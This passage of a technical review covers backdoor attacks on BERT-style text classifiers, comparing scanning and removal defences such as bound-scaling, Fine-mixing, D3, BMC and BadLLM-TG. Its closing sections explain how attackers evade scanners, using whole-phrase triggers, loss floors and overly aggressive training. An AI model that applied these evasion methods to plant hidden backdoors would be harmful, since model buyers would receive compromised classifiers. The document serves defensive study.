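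The researchers knew what kinds of trigger the programme had used. They didn't set the scanner to look for the particular kind in each model. Instead, it tried every combination on a list of the known kinds and reported a backdoor if any of them worked. Round 7 had nine combinations, which differed in features such as the trigger's position and target. The scan times above cover all the combinations. A buyer doesn't have such a list and might not try the position an attacker chose. Adding combinations would slow the scan and give a clean model more chances to be wrongly flagged, so the threshold would need adjusting.

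### One suspect model and no clean reference

Suppose a buyer has one sentiment classifier and 20 clean reviews of each class. The search gives them ten tokens and a loss for each class, but they have no clean model to show what loss is normal. They could use TrojAI's models to set a threshold. This might work for a similar model trained on similar reviews, but the image scanners that failed on the next round's models are a reason for caution.

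If the tokens the search returns hardly change any of the classifier's answers, it has not found a working trigger, whatever the threshold. This is only weak evidence that the model is clean, because the full method missed 6 of 60 backdoored models even with a fitted threshold and a list of trigger types. If the tokens do change the answers but include a word like "awful", they are little evidence of a backdoor, because a clean sentiment model would respond in the same way.

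A string of neutral words that changes nearly every answer is more suspicious, but it isn't proof of a backdoor, since UAT found strong triggers like this in clean models. The buyer could try the string on another sentiment classifier. Shen and colleagues picked their second model at random from the TrojAI collection, so the second model probably doesn't have to match the suspect model closely, and a small one trained on public film reviews might be good enough. If the suspect model sorts a company's support tickets, someone would first have to label enough tickets to train a second classifier.

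When a model has more classes, the buyer can compare their losses. If one class out of ten has a far lower loss than the others, it may be the target. The final test in bound-scaling doesn't use this comparison, so the scores above don't measure how well the comparison would work on its own.

Even with a good threshold, a detection is weak evidence if backdoors are rare. If one model in a hundred has a backdoor and the scanner performs as it did in the smaller experiment, a flagged model has about a one in three chance of being backdoored.

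## Removing the backdoor by constrained fine-tuning, 2018 to 2026

When a scanner flags a model, the buyer can discard it or, if there is no replacement, try to remove the backdoor by further training. The most direct way is to train the model to ignore the trigger that the scan rebuilt. Other methods work without a rebuilt trigger by restricting how the weights move, how much the model learns, or how far a small disturbance can change its output.

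### Unlearning a rebuilt trigger

Shen and colleagues describe unlearning as the attacker's training in reverse. They take the poisoning objective, replace the unknown trigger with the rebuilt one, t̂, and change the sign of the second term. If D′ is the defender's clean data, ŷ the suspected target class, and x ⊕ t̂ the text x with the trigger inserted, the defender minimises:

$$\min_{\theta}\; E_{(x,y)\in D'}\big[\ell(f(x;\theta),\,y) \;-\; \ell(f(x\oplus \hat t;\theta),\,\hat y)\big]$$

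The first term keeps the model accurate on clean text. The second rewards a high loss toward the target class when the trigger is present, and this loss has no maximum. It is 2.3 when the target class has a probability of 10%, 4.6 at 1% and 6.9 at 0.1%. The backdoor no longer works at any of these values, but the objective keeps improving as the loss rises. The clean loss can't fall below zero, so eventually only the second term can improve the objective much, and gradient descent may lower clean accuracy to increase the loss on triggered text.

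The second term also has its largest gradient after the backdoor has gone, when it is no longer needed. Suppose a two-class model gives a triggered text a probability p of belonging to the target class. Gradient descent on this term lowers the target class's score relative to the other class's, and the gradient with respect to the difference between the two scores has size 1 − p. This is only 0.01 while the backdoor works and p is 99%, but rises to 0.99 once the backdoor has gone and p is 1%.

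Another problem is that the average includes texts whose correct label is the target class. If that class is "positive", the objective pushes the model's predictions for positive reviews containing the trigger towards "negative", which could turn the trigger into a backdoor for the opposite class.

The paper's appendix gives a recipe without these problems. Shen and colleagues took 10% of the training data, inserted the rebuilt trigger into a fifth of those examples, and gave them their correct labels. Ordinary training on this mixture minimises:

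$$\min_{\theta}\; 0.8\,E\,\ell(f(x;\theta),\,y) \;+\; 0.2\,E\,\ell(f(x\oplus \hat t;\theta),\,y)$$

Neither term can fall below zero, so training has a natural end. In the two-class example, the force on a triggered text from the other class is now p, which is large while the backdoor works and shrinks as the backdoor disappears. Positive reviews with the trigger stay positive. The paper says that its experiments optimise the first objective, but correct labels only make sense with the second, so the experiments probably used the second.

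The fine-tuning recipe needs far more data than the scan, which used 20 examples per class. It uses a tenth of the training set, which for SST-2 is 692 of 6,920 sentences, and about 138 of those would contain the rebuilt trigger.

### What unlearning achieved

Shen and colleagues repaired 20 backdoored models for each of the three TrojAI tasks and for each of three stealthier attacks. Two of these attacks were *Hidden Killer*, which changes the sentence structure, and the synonym attack from *Turn the Combination Lock*. The third was SOS, the attack by Yang and colleagues that fires only when the whole trigger phrase is present. The averages were:

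| Models | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 98.0% | 5.1% | 90.9% | 89.2% |
| Entity recognition | 95.7% | 3.2% | 97.8% | 95.9% |
| Question answering | 99.8% | 9.1% | 72.7% | 72.0% |
| Sentence structure | 97.8% | 9.5% | 90.1% | 89.9% |
| Synonyms | 95.8% | 7.2% | 92.4% | 92.6% |
| Whole phrase (SOS) | 92.2% | 25.6% | 91.2% | 90.7% |

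The paper's introduction reports that removing the backdoor lowered the attack success rate from 0.987 to 0.058. The average across the three TrojAI tasks is 0.978 before removal and 0.058 after, so 0.987 is probably a typo with two digits swapped.

The result for SOS is the weakest, and the average may hide large differences between models. An average ASR of 25.6% could mean that all 20 models still respond to about a quarter of triggered reviews, or that the defence had no effect on four models, which kept an ASR of 92%, while the other 16 fell to 9%.

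Shen and colleagues don't report results for the same fine-tuning without the rebuilt trigger, so the table doesn't show how much the trigger contributed. They also don't compare their method with any other removal method. They say the removal methods that work for images are hard to adapt to text.

The final ASR also has to be compared with a clean model's. In *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained BERT on SST-2 after deleting every poisoned example. These clean models had an ASR of 11% for a rare word and 12% for an inserted sentence, but 30% for a changed sentence structure and 28% for Bible style. The last two are presumably higher because an automatic rewrite often loses the sentiment of the original.

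The repaired models of Shen and colleagues had an ASR of 9.5% for the changed structure on the same dataset, well below 30%. The two groups may have prepared their test sentences differently. Unlearning may also have gone too far and taught the models to treat signs of rewriting as evidence against the target class.

### Why clean fine-tuning stalls

A defender who hasn't reconstructed the trigger can still fine-tune the model on clean data to try to remove the backdoor. Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, studied why this often fails on images. They planted four kinds of backdoor in an image classifier and fine-tuned it on all the available clean images, so that a shortage of data couldn't explain a failure. The loss on clean images fell, but for every backdoor except the *BadNets* patch, the loss toward the target class on triggered images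 stayed low, so the trigger still worked.

They then moved the weights further in the same direction. If θ_init are the backdoored weights and θ_ft the fine-tuned ones, the points on this line are:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{init} + t\,(\theta_{ft} - \theta_{init})$$

At t = 1 the network has its fine-tuned weights, and at t = 2 every weight has moved twice as far from its starting value. Slightly beyond t = 1, the backdoor loss rose steeply and the attack success rate (ASR) fell, while the clean loss hardly changed. Fine-tuning had moved the weights in a useful direction but stopped too early, because moving them further would not have lowered the clean loss.

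Their method, D3, therefore looks for weights as far as possible from the backdoored ones, on condition that the clean loss L_clean stays below a limit ε:

$$\max_{\theta}\; d(\theta,\,\theta_{init}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{clean}(\theta) \le \epsilon$$

In practice, D3 replaces the strict limit with a penalty of λ · max(0, L_clean − ε). With ε at 0.10, a clean loss of 0.08 adds no penalty and a loss of 0.15 adds 0.05λ. D3 measures distance over only one or a few layers, because moving the whole network far from its original weights would make it overfit the small clean dataset. It also keeps the overall size of those layers' weights fixed. Otherwise, fine-tuning could increase the distance by multiplying a layer's weights by a constant, without changing the predicted class.

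Wei and colleagues report that D3 matched and often outperformed eight other removal methods against seven image attacks. Their explanation for why distance helps is weaker than the experiment. They assume that the backdoored weights lie at a minimum of the backdoor loss, and approximate the loss nearby as:

$$L_{bd}(\theta_t) - L_{bd}(\theta_{init}) \approx \tfrac{t^2}{2}\,(\theta_{ft}-\theta_{init})^{\top} H\,(\theta_{ft}-\theta_{init})$$

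The matrix H describes the curvature of the backdoor loss in each direction. At a minimum of that loss, no direction curves downwards, so moving away can't lower the loss under this approximation. But some directions may be flat, and fine-tuning could move the weights a long way along those without removing the backdoor. Text models have obvious flat directions, because the embedding of a token that appears in neither the clean data nor the trigger can move any distance without affecting either loss.

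Pruning, an older alternative to adjusting the weights, deletes neurons like those in *BadNets* that responded only to the sticker. Fine-Pruning (2018) removes neurons associated with the backdoor, then fine-tunes the network to recover its accuracy. Adversarial neuron pruning (2021) also removes selected neurons. Both methods were designed for images, and an adapted version of Fine-Pruning did badly on text.

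### Mixing in the original weights

A text defender has an advantage that many image defenders lack, because most text classifiers start from a public model such as BERT, and clean copies are easy to find. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, use such a copy to overwrite most of the suspect model. With w_pre as the original weights and w_B as the backdoored ones, the mixed weights are:

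$$w_{mix} = w_{pre}\odot(1-m) \;+\; w_B\odot m$$

The mask m contains a random 0 or 1 for each weight, and the reserve ratio ρ is the share of ones. At ρ = 0.2, close to the best value in one experiment, four-fifths of the weights return to their original values and the rest keep the values the attacker gave them. The defender then fine-tunes the mixed model on a few clean sentences.

Mixing disrupts both the task and the backdoor. Fine-tuning on the clean sentences then restores only the task, because they contain nothing that would teach the model the backdoor again. The remaining fifth of the weights still helps with the task, since fine-tuning the original BERT on the same 64 sentences reached only 76% accuracy on SST-2.

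Zhang and colleagues tested seven word and sentence attacks on three sets of reviews, with 64 clean sentences for each repair. They fixed a minimum clean accuracy in advance, two to three points below a normal model's, and chose ρ to stay above it. The average clean accuracy and ASR were:

| | SST-2 | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.7%, ASR 100% | 93.3%, ASR 100% | 95.5%, ASR 100% |
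| Clean fine-tuning | 91.4%, ASR 100% | 92.6%, ASR 100% | 94.7%, ASR 100% |
| Fine-Pruning | 91.1%, ASR 100% | 92.0%, ASR 100% | 94.4%, ASR 99.7% |
| Fine-mixing | 89.5%, ASR 17% | 91.6%, ASR 18% | 93.6%, ASR 12% |

Clean fine-tuning on 64 sentences had almost no effect on the backdoors. This makes it more likely that the rebuilt trigger caused the drop in ASR in Shen and colleagues' experiments, although they fine-tuned on much more data. On SST-2, the remaining ASR of 17% is not far above the 11% to 12% of a clean model. The IMDB average includes one rare-word attack that still had an ASR of 66%.

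The comparison may be unfair to Fine-Pruning. Zhang and colleagues' version set individual weights with large values to zero, whereas the image method removes neurons. Their version also removed the backdoor when they kept less than a fifth of the weights, but accuracy then fell outside the limit. Resetting weights to BERT's values does less damage than setting them to zero.

Random mixing can't reliably repair a backdoor that lies in the embedding of a rare word such as "cf", which clean fine-tuning hardly changes. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a separate step called embedding purification. For each word i, they measure how far its embedding has moved from BERT's original, ‖δ_i‖, and compare that with how often the word occurs in normal text, f_i:

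$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\|\delta_i\|}{\log(\max(f_i,\,20))}$$

A common word's embedding moves a lot in fine-tuning because the word appears in many examples. A rare word's embedding should hardly move unless someone has repeatedly added the word to the training data or edited the embedding directly. In one SST-2 model, the trigger's score was 0.44 and every other word scored below 0.1. The defender resets the 200 highest-scoring words to their original embeddings.

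Against an attack that changes only the trigger's embedding, Fine-mixing left an attack success rate (ASR) of 45% without this step and 14% with it. An attacker who knows about the step can penalise changes to the trigger's embedding, which forces the backdoor into the other weights. Fine-mixing still lowered the ASR of that attack to 22% on SST-2.

The method also worked against the trigger that changed sentence structure, lowering ASR from 98% to 22% while reducing accuracy by 2.3 points. It did worst on tasks that compare two sentences. These are harder to relearn from a few examples, so Zhang and colleagues accepted a loss of about ten points of accuracy. Even then, the ASR for one inserted-sentence attack was 89% on pairs of Quora questions and 86% on pairs of questions and possible answers. With 512 clean examples instead of 64, these figures fell to 38% and 22%.

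Fine-mixing requires the buyer to know which public model the classifier started from and to have a clean copy of it. This is easy if the attacker fine-tuned a standard BERT, but if the attacker also supplied a supposedly specialised base model, there may be no clean copy to mix in.

### Limiting how much the model learns

Defenders who train the classifier themselves on poisoned data can try to stop the training before the model learns the backdoor. In *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), Zhu, Qin and colleagues found that RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, learned the real task first and the trigger later. They tried three ways of keeping it in the first stage: training for fewer epochs, lowering the learning rate and limiting the model's capacity to change.

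For the last of these, they freeze RoBERTa and train a small set of additional weights, V. They don't adjust V directly, but generate it from a trainable vector E:

$$V = P_2\,\sigma(P_1 E)$$

Here P₁ compresses E to a few values, σ is a simple non-linear function, and P₂ expands the result to the full size of V. The bottleneck is the number of values P₁ outputs. For a rare-word trigger on SST-2, narrowing the bottleneck from 32 to 4 lowered ASR from 97% to 8%, while accuracy fell only from 94.5% to 93.7%.

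Zhu and colleagues describe this as limiting the model's capacity, but the formula doesn't limit which weights are possible. P₂ is also trainable and has at least one weight for every entry of V, so even a bottleneck of one number can produce any V. A narrower bottleneck makes V change more slowly, because fewer products contribute to each entry, so it may work much like a lower learning rate.

Other triggers were harder to suppress. For an inserted sentence and for Bible style on SST-2, going from the loosest to the strictest setting had these effects:

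| Change | Inserted sentence: ASR | Accuracy | Bible style: ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck from 32 to 1 | 100% → 42% | 94.6% → 92.8% | 86% → 61% | 94.7% → 91.4% |
| Epochs from 15 to 1 | 100% → 35% | 94.6% → 90.8% | 87% → 62% | 94.3% → 93.8% |
| Learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 100% → 61% | 94.8% → 91.6% | 86% → 42% | 94.2% → 91.8% |

The more examples the attacker poisons, the earlier the model learns the trigger. When the trigger was a changed sentence structure, raising the poisoning rate from 10% to 20% increased the attack success rate (ASR) from 42% to 66% with the narrowest bottleneck. On AG News articles, neither fewer epochs nor a lower learning rate reduced the ASR for this trigger much. In practice, a defender would also have to choose these settings without knowing the ASR, because measuring it requires the trigger.

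The restriction also suppresses rare but legitimate patterns. Zhu and colleagues mixed 464 AG News articles into the 6,920 film-review sentences of SST-2 and trained one model on both tasks. Narrowing the bottleneck from 32 to 1 lowered accuracy on the film reviews from 94.6% to 92.2%, but on the news articles it fell from 95% to 71%. A moderation filter trained this way might miss an uncommon kind of abuse because, like the trigger, it is rare in the training data.

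The approach carried over only partly to images. Zhu and colleagues took an image classifier pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained it on poisoned CIFAR-10 images. Training for fewer epochs at a lower learning rate weakened a patch trigger, at some cost in accuracy, but didn't stop a trigger blended into the whole image.

Researchers disagree about whether models learn the task before the backdoor. Earlier work on images found that loss falls faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones. Zhu and colleagues suggest that pre-training explains the disagreement, because a pre-trained model already has features suited to the real task and can learn it quickly, especially at a low learning rate.

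*Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space* (2024) makes nearly the opposite assumption, that the backdoor is the simpler rule and a language model tends to learn it in preference to the real task. The backdoor rule is "low-frequency", meaning that the output changes little as the rest of the text varies, while the real task depends on finer differences. The paper's method, MuScleLoRA, multiplies the inputs to one of the last layers by several scaling factors. If a function completes ten cycles as its input goes from 0 to 1, stretching the input by a factor of five leaves two cycles per unit. This makes the real task easier for the model to learn. MuScleLoRA also aligns gradients during training and limits the model's capacity with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains two small matrices in place of each large one. Zhu and colleagues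 had found that ordinary LoRA alone is a poor defence.

*BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested MuScleLoRA against four kinds of trigger on three datasets, with 20% of the training data poisoned. The average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 93% to 28%, and average accuracy fell from 91.9% to 87.2%, but the results varied widely by trigger. On AG News, the ASR after training was 2% for a rare word and 3% for Bible style, but 100% for an inserted sentence and 97% for a changed structure. These figures come from a paper proposing a rival method, so MuScleLoRA may not have been ideally tuned.

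A defender who has the training data can also remove the poisoned examples and train normally. Wang and colleagues' method, BMC, lists every word, phrase, structure and style that occurs in more than 0.5% of the examples. It inserts each one into examples that lack it. If at least 85% of those examples then move to one class, BMC treats the inserted feature as a suspected trigger and deletes all training examples that contain it. Over four attacks and three datasets, BMC lowered average ASR from 93.4% to 11.2% and accuracy from 92.7% to 91.9%.

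Wang and colleagues also compared BMC with moderate fitting, using RoBERTa on SST-2. When the trigger was a rare word, the attack success rate was 6% with BMC and 11% with moderate fitting. When the trigger was a changed sentence structure, it was 29% with BMC and 42% with moderate fitting. Accuracy was slightly higher with BMC in both cases.

Class words caused BMC's largest loss of accuracy. On HSOL, a collection of tweets labelled for hate speech and offensive language, it correctly flagged the planted "tq" but also three common slurs. It deleted every tweet containing them, and accuracy fell from 95.6% to 90.2%. BMC would also have missed the phrase "Tell me seriously" at its default threshold of 0.5%, because Li and colleagues needed to poison only about 0.25% of the IMDB training set to plant it.

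### Training against the worst disturbance

A defender can also train the model to resist whatever small disturbance would harm it most, without first deciding what the trigger is. The image method I-BAU (2022) does this by solving:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le r}\; E\,\ell(f(x+\delta;\theta),\,y)$$

The method alternates between two steps. The inner step searches for one change δ, no larger than r, that causes the most errors when added to every clean image. The outer step trains the network to classify the changed images correctly. If the network has a backdoor, the most harmful small change is likely to resemble the trigger. The defender doesn't need to know the target class. Because the search continues as the network changes, it can find a second trigger after the first has stopped working. Wei and colleagues note that methods that reconstruct triggers during fine-tuning often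 need more computation.

Words cannot be changed by small amounts, so BEEAR (2024) and CROW (2025) instead perturb the vectors inside language models that generate text. The perturbation never has to be converted into a real token, which is the hardest part of text trigger inversion. But the search may again settle on meaningless vectors, and training would then correct harmless weaknesses and leave the real trigger working.

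### A language model that writes the triggers

The method in *BadLLM-TG* trains against real text instead. Its defender has the poisoned training set, and uses a large language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, to work out what the trigger is and add it to other examples. Zhang and colleagues, a different group from the one behind Fine-mixing, do this in three stages:

1. They train a classifier on the poisoned data and record how much its confidence in each example varies early in training. They assume that poisoned examples vary the most, so the most common label among the top 5% should be the target class.
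2. They show Llama examples from that class and ask it to describe any suspicious pattern. Llama then rewrites examples from the other classes to include the pattern, and the backdoored classifier scores the results. Llama uses the scores to revise its instructions and tries again. Its weights don't change.
3. They use the final instructions to add the suspected trigger to the whole training set, then train the classifier on the original and altered texts together.

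In one example, Llama identified "cf" in a poisoned review as a possible trigger, then added it to a clean review. The classifier's two scores changed from 2.5 and −2.9 to −2.7 and 3.0, which reversed the classification and confirmed the guess. A defender using bound-scaling has a much harder task because they never see a poisoned text.

The ASR before and after this treatment was:

| Trigger | SST-2 | HSOL | AG News |
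|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 96% → 15% | 99% → 19% | 84% → 10% |
| Inserted sentence | 99% → 1% | 100% → 8% | 100% → 6% |
| Bible style | 70% → 25% | 85% → 11% | 100% → 20% |
| Sentence structure | 95% → 14% | 98% → 29% | 94% → 14% |

Average ASR fell from 93.3% to 14.3%, a drop of 79 points, although the abstract gives 76.2%. Average accuracy fell from 91.9% to 88.6%. Most individual losses were small, but for the changed structure on SST-2, accuracy fell from 91% to 70%. The ASR in that case, 14%, is half what Wang and colleagues measured for a clean model, so the treatment seems to have damaged the classifier rather than just removed the backdoor.

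The HSOL results may contain a copying error. The reported accuracy is exactly 89.54% for three of the four triggers, and the same figure appears for two of the rival defences, which would be an unlikely coincidence.

Zhang and colleagues also leave a step in the training unexplained. They describe the altered texts as having their true labels, but the defender doesn't know which of the original examples are poisoned. The poisoned examples presumably keep the attacker's label, so the correctly labelled ones have to outweigh them.

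### When the rebuilt trigger is wrong

Unlearning a rebuilt trigger changes the model's response to the attacker's real trigger, even if the two differ, as long as both act through some of the same internal features. If a model has learned to respond to any three words of a ten-word sentence, training it to ignore three of those words also weakens its response to the full sentence. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is why BadLLM-TG worked better on inserted sentences than on rare words.

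The structure and synonym attacks are stronger evidence because they have no fixed trigger to rebuild. Shen and colleagues still lowered the attack success rate (ASR) for these attacks to below 10% with ten rebuilt tokens, so the tokens must have activated some of the same features as the attacks.

Poor triggers can also leave a backdoor almost untouched. Zhang and colleagues removed parts of BadLLM-TG to see what each contributed, apparently on the HSOL tweets. The ASR after treatment was:

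| Version | Rare word | Inserted sentence | Bible style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 19% | 8% | 11% | 29% |
| Without repeated revision | 39% | 100% | 62% | 97% |
| Without the classifier's scores | 26% | 66% | 56% | 100% |
| Without identifying the target class | 29% | 70% | 95% | 57% |

Llama's first guess at the inserted sentence, used without revision, did not weaken the backdoor. A guess at a rare word is more likely to be entirely right because there is only one word to find. The paper says that these parts of the method hardly affect clean accuracy, but removing the classifier's scores lowered it by 37 points when the trigger was a changed sentence structure. A wrong guess at the trigger can therefore lower clean accuracy as well as leave the backdoor in place.

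If the search misses a rare word such as "cf", unlearning will probably leave the attacker's embedding in place, although the layers above it may change enough to weaken the backdoor. Resetting suspicious embeddings, as Fine-mixing does, would address this even if the defender doesn't know the word.

A model backdoored with SOS already classifies texts with an incomplete trigger phrase correctly, so inserting such a fragment and training on the correct label produces almost no error and barely changes the weights. If the search settles on unrelated words that happen to change the model's output, unlearning removes the response to those words rather than to the trigger. When those words indicate a class, as "awful" does, the model loses evidence it needs for its task.

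Without the real trigger, the defender can't easily tell whether unlearning has worked. Scanning the repaired model again could reveal another trigger, but if the first scan missed the real one, a second scan with the same method may miss it too.

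## Attacks and training choices that hide a backdoor from the search

Bound-scaling can find a backdoor if some fixed string of tokens sends most clean texts to the target class, that string has a very low loss, and the loss falls gradually towards it from some distance away. An attacker can plant a backdoor that breaks any of these conditions, sometimes without a special kind of trigger.

### Triggers with no fixed words

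Shen and colleagues also ran their scanner on the three stealthier attacks from their removal experiments, with 20 backdoored and 20 clean models for each. With a loss threshold of 0.3, its accuracy was 0.95 on *Hidden Killer*, which changes sentence structure, and 1.00 on *Turn the Combination Lock*, which substitutes synonyms. On SOS, which needs the whole phrase, its accuracy was 0.875, but only after the researchers raised the threshold to 1.

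The first two results are surprising, since neither attack has a fixed trigger to rebuild. The scanner can work without the trigger because it only has to find ten tokens that have a lower loss in the backdoored model than any it can find in a clean one. Li and colleagues later pointed out that Shen's group hadn't shown that its search recovers the attacker's actual trigger.

The search may instead find words that the rewriting leaves behind, such as the "when you" or "if you" that opens many *Hidden Killer* texts. PICCOLO probably found words of this kind. The synonym attack picks substitutes from limited lists, so words such as "practically" probably recur too.

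Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CLIBE*, argue that such a search succeeds only with a lucky choice of clean texts. In their tests, bound-scaling and PICCOLO found effective words for a sentence-structure backdoor with some sets of clean texts but not with others. They calculate that a randomly drawn set has less than a 5% chance of being one on which the words reach an attack success rate (ASR) of 80%. For comparison, a string that works on 60% of all texts would work on at least 16 of 20 random texts (80%) about 5% of the time. A defender can't choose a favourable set without knowing the trigger.

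Zeng and colleagues also ran the published bound-scaling code on 40 BERT models trained on SST-2, with the same kind of sentence-structure backdoor. It detected three of them. Its ROC-AUC was 0.27, so the clean models usually looked more suspicious than the backdoored ones. They gave bound-scaling the threshold that produced its best score with no more than 10% false alarms, so a badly chosen threshold can't explain the poor result.

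The gap between three detections out of 40 and an accuracy of 0.95 is far too large to be due to chance. Shen's group was testing its own method, while Zeng's group was testing a competitor's, and the clean texts may have differed in the way Zeng and colleagues describe. Shen and colleagues also don't mention using separate models to choose the threshold of 0.3, so 0.95 may be the best accuracy any threshold could have achieved on those 40 models. At the least, a buyer shouldn't rely on bound-scaling to find a trigger of this kind.

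### A phrase that works only when complete

When a few words of a long trigger are enough to set off the backdoor, each correct word lowers the loss and guides the search to the next. The SOS attack removes this guidance because an incomplete trigger phrase has no effect. This shrinks the region of low loss around the trigger, so Shen and colleagues treat SOS as an adaptive attack against their method.

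Shen and colleagues used a threshold of 1 for SOS, which is very lenient. A loss of 1 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the target class, and these models sort film reviews into only two classes. A string could therefore pass as a trigger even if the typical review keeps its original label, or if it works on most reviews but fails badly on a few. The scanner still classified 35 of 40 models correctly, so the losses of backdoored and clean models did differ. But a defender who had chosen a threshold of 0.3 based on the other two attacks would presumably have missed many of the SOS models, and the paper doesn't report the accuracy at that threshold.

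### Keeping the triggered loss from falling too low

An attacker can also train the model so that even the complete, correct trigger has a fairly high loss. Shen and colleagues tested this by changing the second term of the poisoning objective:

$$E_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\ell(f(x;\theta),\,y) \;+\; E_{(x^*,y^*)\sim D^*}\,\max\big(\ell(f(x^*;\theta),\,y^*)-\phi,\;0\big)$$

Once the loss on a triggered text has fallen to the floor φ, the second term is zero and no longer pushes it down. For each floor and task, the researchers mixed ten backdoored models with ten clean ones. The scanner's accuracy and the attack's success rate were:

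| Floor φ | Sentiment | Entity recognition | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95, ASR 99% | 0.90, ASR 94% | 0.90, ASR 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.90, ASR 96% | 0.90, ASR 94% | 0.90, ASR 96% |
| 0.5 | 0.85, ASR 85% | 0.85, ASR 81% | 0.80, ASR 79% |
| 1 | 0.65, ASR 53% | 0.55, ASR 45% | 0.60, ASR 43% |

At a floor of 1, the scanner is little better than guessing, which would give an accuracy of 0.5. Shen and colleagues argue that this hardly helps the attacker, because the attack success rate falls too, and an attacker can't have both a high success rate and a loss high enough to avoid detection.

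A higher loss does not necessarily mean a lower attack success rate. An attack succeeds whenever the target class has the highest probability, whereas the loss depends on the probability itself. With two classes, the target class needs more than 50%, which corresponds to a loss below 0.69. A model that gave the target class 60% on every triggered text would have a success rate of 100% and a loss of 0.51. With a loss floor of 1, training can stop when the target class has only 37%, and the text still gets its original label. The sentiment models' low success rate at this floor therefore follows largely from how the loss is calculated, and an attacker would have no reason to choose that floor.

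A model that gives the target class only a slightly higher probability than the other class on its training texts will give the other class a higher probability on some new texts, which probably explains the success rate of 85% at a floor of 0.5. The success rate also fell for entity recognition and question answering, where there are more possible outputs and one with a probability of 37% may well be the most likely. So the trade-off seems real for this way of training. But 85% is still enough for a spammer, and Shen and colleagues tried no floor between 0.5 and 1.

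It is also unclear why detection remained so good at 0.5. A scanner with a threshold of 0.3 should miss a trigger whose loss is 0.5. Either the threshold was higher in this test, or the search found ten tokens that worked better than the attacker's trigger, for example by repeating one of its words.

### Training more or less than usual

Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence against the claimed trade-off in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, whose final version appeared in November 2025. They kept the attacks the same and varied only how intensively they trained the model on the poisoned data. TrojAI and similar collections use typical training settings, which plant a backdoor quickly and reliably. But an attacker has to train the model only once, and may care more about escaping detection than about a perfect success rate.

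They trained RoBERTa on SST-2 and on forum posts labelled for hate speech. The trigger was a rare word, an inserted sentence or a changed sentence structure. Moderate training used typical settings and stopped soon after the backdoor became effective. Conservative training used less poisoned data and smaller steps. Aggressive training used larger steps and continued long after the model had learned the trigger.

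First, Yan and colleagues checked the scanners on 140 sentiment models from the ninth round of TrojAI, half of them backdoored. Bound-scaling detected 69% of the backdoored models and cleared 83% of the clean ones, for an overall accuracy of 76%. PICCOLO detected 81% and cleared 96%. Shen's group had measured 95% accuracy for bound-scaling on the sixth round. Yan and colleagues ran both programs as released, so part of the difference may be due to tuning that Shen's group did for its own test.

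They then ran bound-scaling, PICCOLO and a third detector on their own models, which gave 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. In 12 of the 18, conservative and aggressive training each made the backdoor harder to detect than moderate training did. In some of the other six, detection could hardly get worse, because PICCOLO already detected almost none of the moderately trained SST-2 models. Aggressive training was more effective against bound-scaling, and conservative training was more effective against PICCOLO.

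To see why, Yan and colleagues mapped the loss around the true trigger in models with the inserted sentence. In the aggressively trained model, the loss was nearly flat over a wide area and fell steeply only very close to the trigger. The model had fitted the trigger so tightly that similar inputs no longer had an effect. The trigger had a low loss, as bound-scaling requires, but gradient descent had no slope to follow from farther away. Backtracking helps a search that has settled in the wrong place, but here each new attempt would have to land close to the trigger by chance.

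The conservatively trained model had the opposite problem. Its loss decreased towards the trigger but was still about 5.0 at the trigger itself, compared with 0.6 after moderate training, so a search could find the trigger and reject it.

The figure of 5.0 is hard to reconcile with the success rates. With this trigger, the conservatively trained models had an ASR of 74% on SST-2 and 91% on the hate-speech data. With two classes, each success has a loss below 0.69, so the failures would need an average loss of at least 17, which corresponds to a probability of less than one in ten million for the target label. Yan and colleagues probably measured the loss on different texts, or with the trigger in a different position. Their explanation doesn't depend on the exact number, because training that stops early with small steps should leave a higher loss.

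The attack success rates show how little the attacker gives up:

| Trigger and dataset | Conservative | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word, SST-2 | 75% | 78% | 100% |
| Rare word, hate speech | 79% | 91% | 100% |
| Inserted sentence, SST-2 | 74% | 90% | 100% |
| Inserted sentence, hate speech | 91% | 98% | 100% |
| Sentence structure, SST-2 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Sentence structure, hate speech | 78% | 88% | 100% |

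Clean accuracy stayed between 91% and 95%. Conservative training lowered the attack success rate by up to 16 points, which fits the trade-off that Shen and colleagues described. Aggressive training raised the success rate to 100% in five of six cases and also made the backdoor harder for bound-scaling to find. The trade-off therefore applies to attackers who keep the loss high, but not to attackers who make the trigger hard to approach.

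The third detector was a meta-classifier, which classifies models from their weights instead of searching for a trigger. Yan and colleagues trained 100 models, half of them backdoored, and recorded simple statistics of each layer's weights, such as the mean and the maximum. They then trained a second classifier to recognise backdoored models from these statistics. On the hate-speech data, changing the training intensity lowered its detection rate from 100% to 0%. Aggressive training had moved the weights much further than in any of the models used to train the meta-classifier.

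Yan and colleagues suggest using models trained at different intensities to set a scanner's rules. This could help a meta-classifier, but bound-scaling would need a higher threshold to catch triggers with a higher loss, and more clean models would then fall below it because of their class words. Raising the threshold wouldn't help against aggressive training, since the search never reaches the trigger.

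The study covers only one type of model and, except on the TrojAI models, reports detection rates without the matching false-alarm rates. Its result is still the more worrying one for a buyer, because even an attacker who doesn't know about bound-scaling could train a model for too long.

### Changing the weights instead of the text

Zeng and colleagues designed CLIBE for triggers that differ from one text to the next. They considered sentence structure, writing styles such as poetry, and continuations written by a language model. In the last case, the classifier learns to respond to the difference between machine-written and human text. None of these triggers has a fixed string to rebuild, so CLIBE makes small changes to the model's weights and measures how easily those changes push clean texts into the target class.

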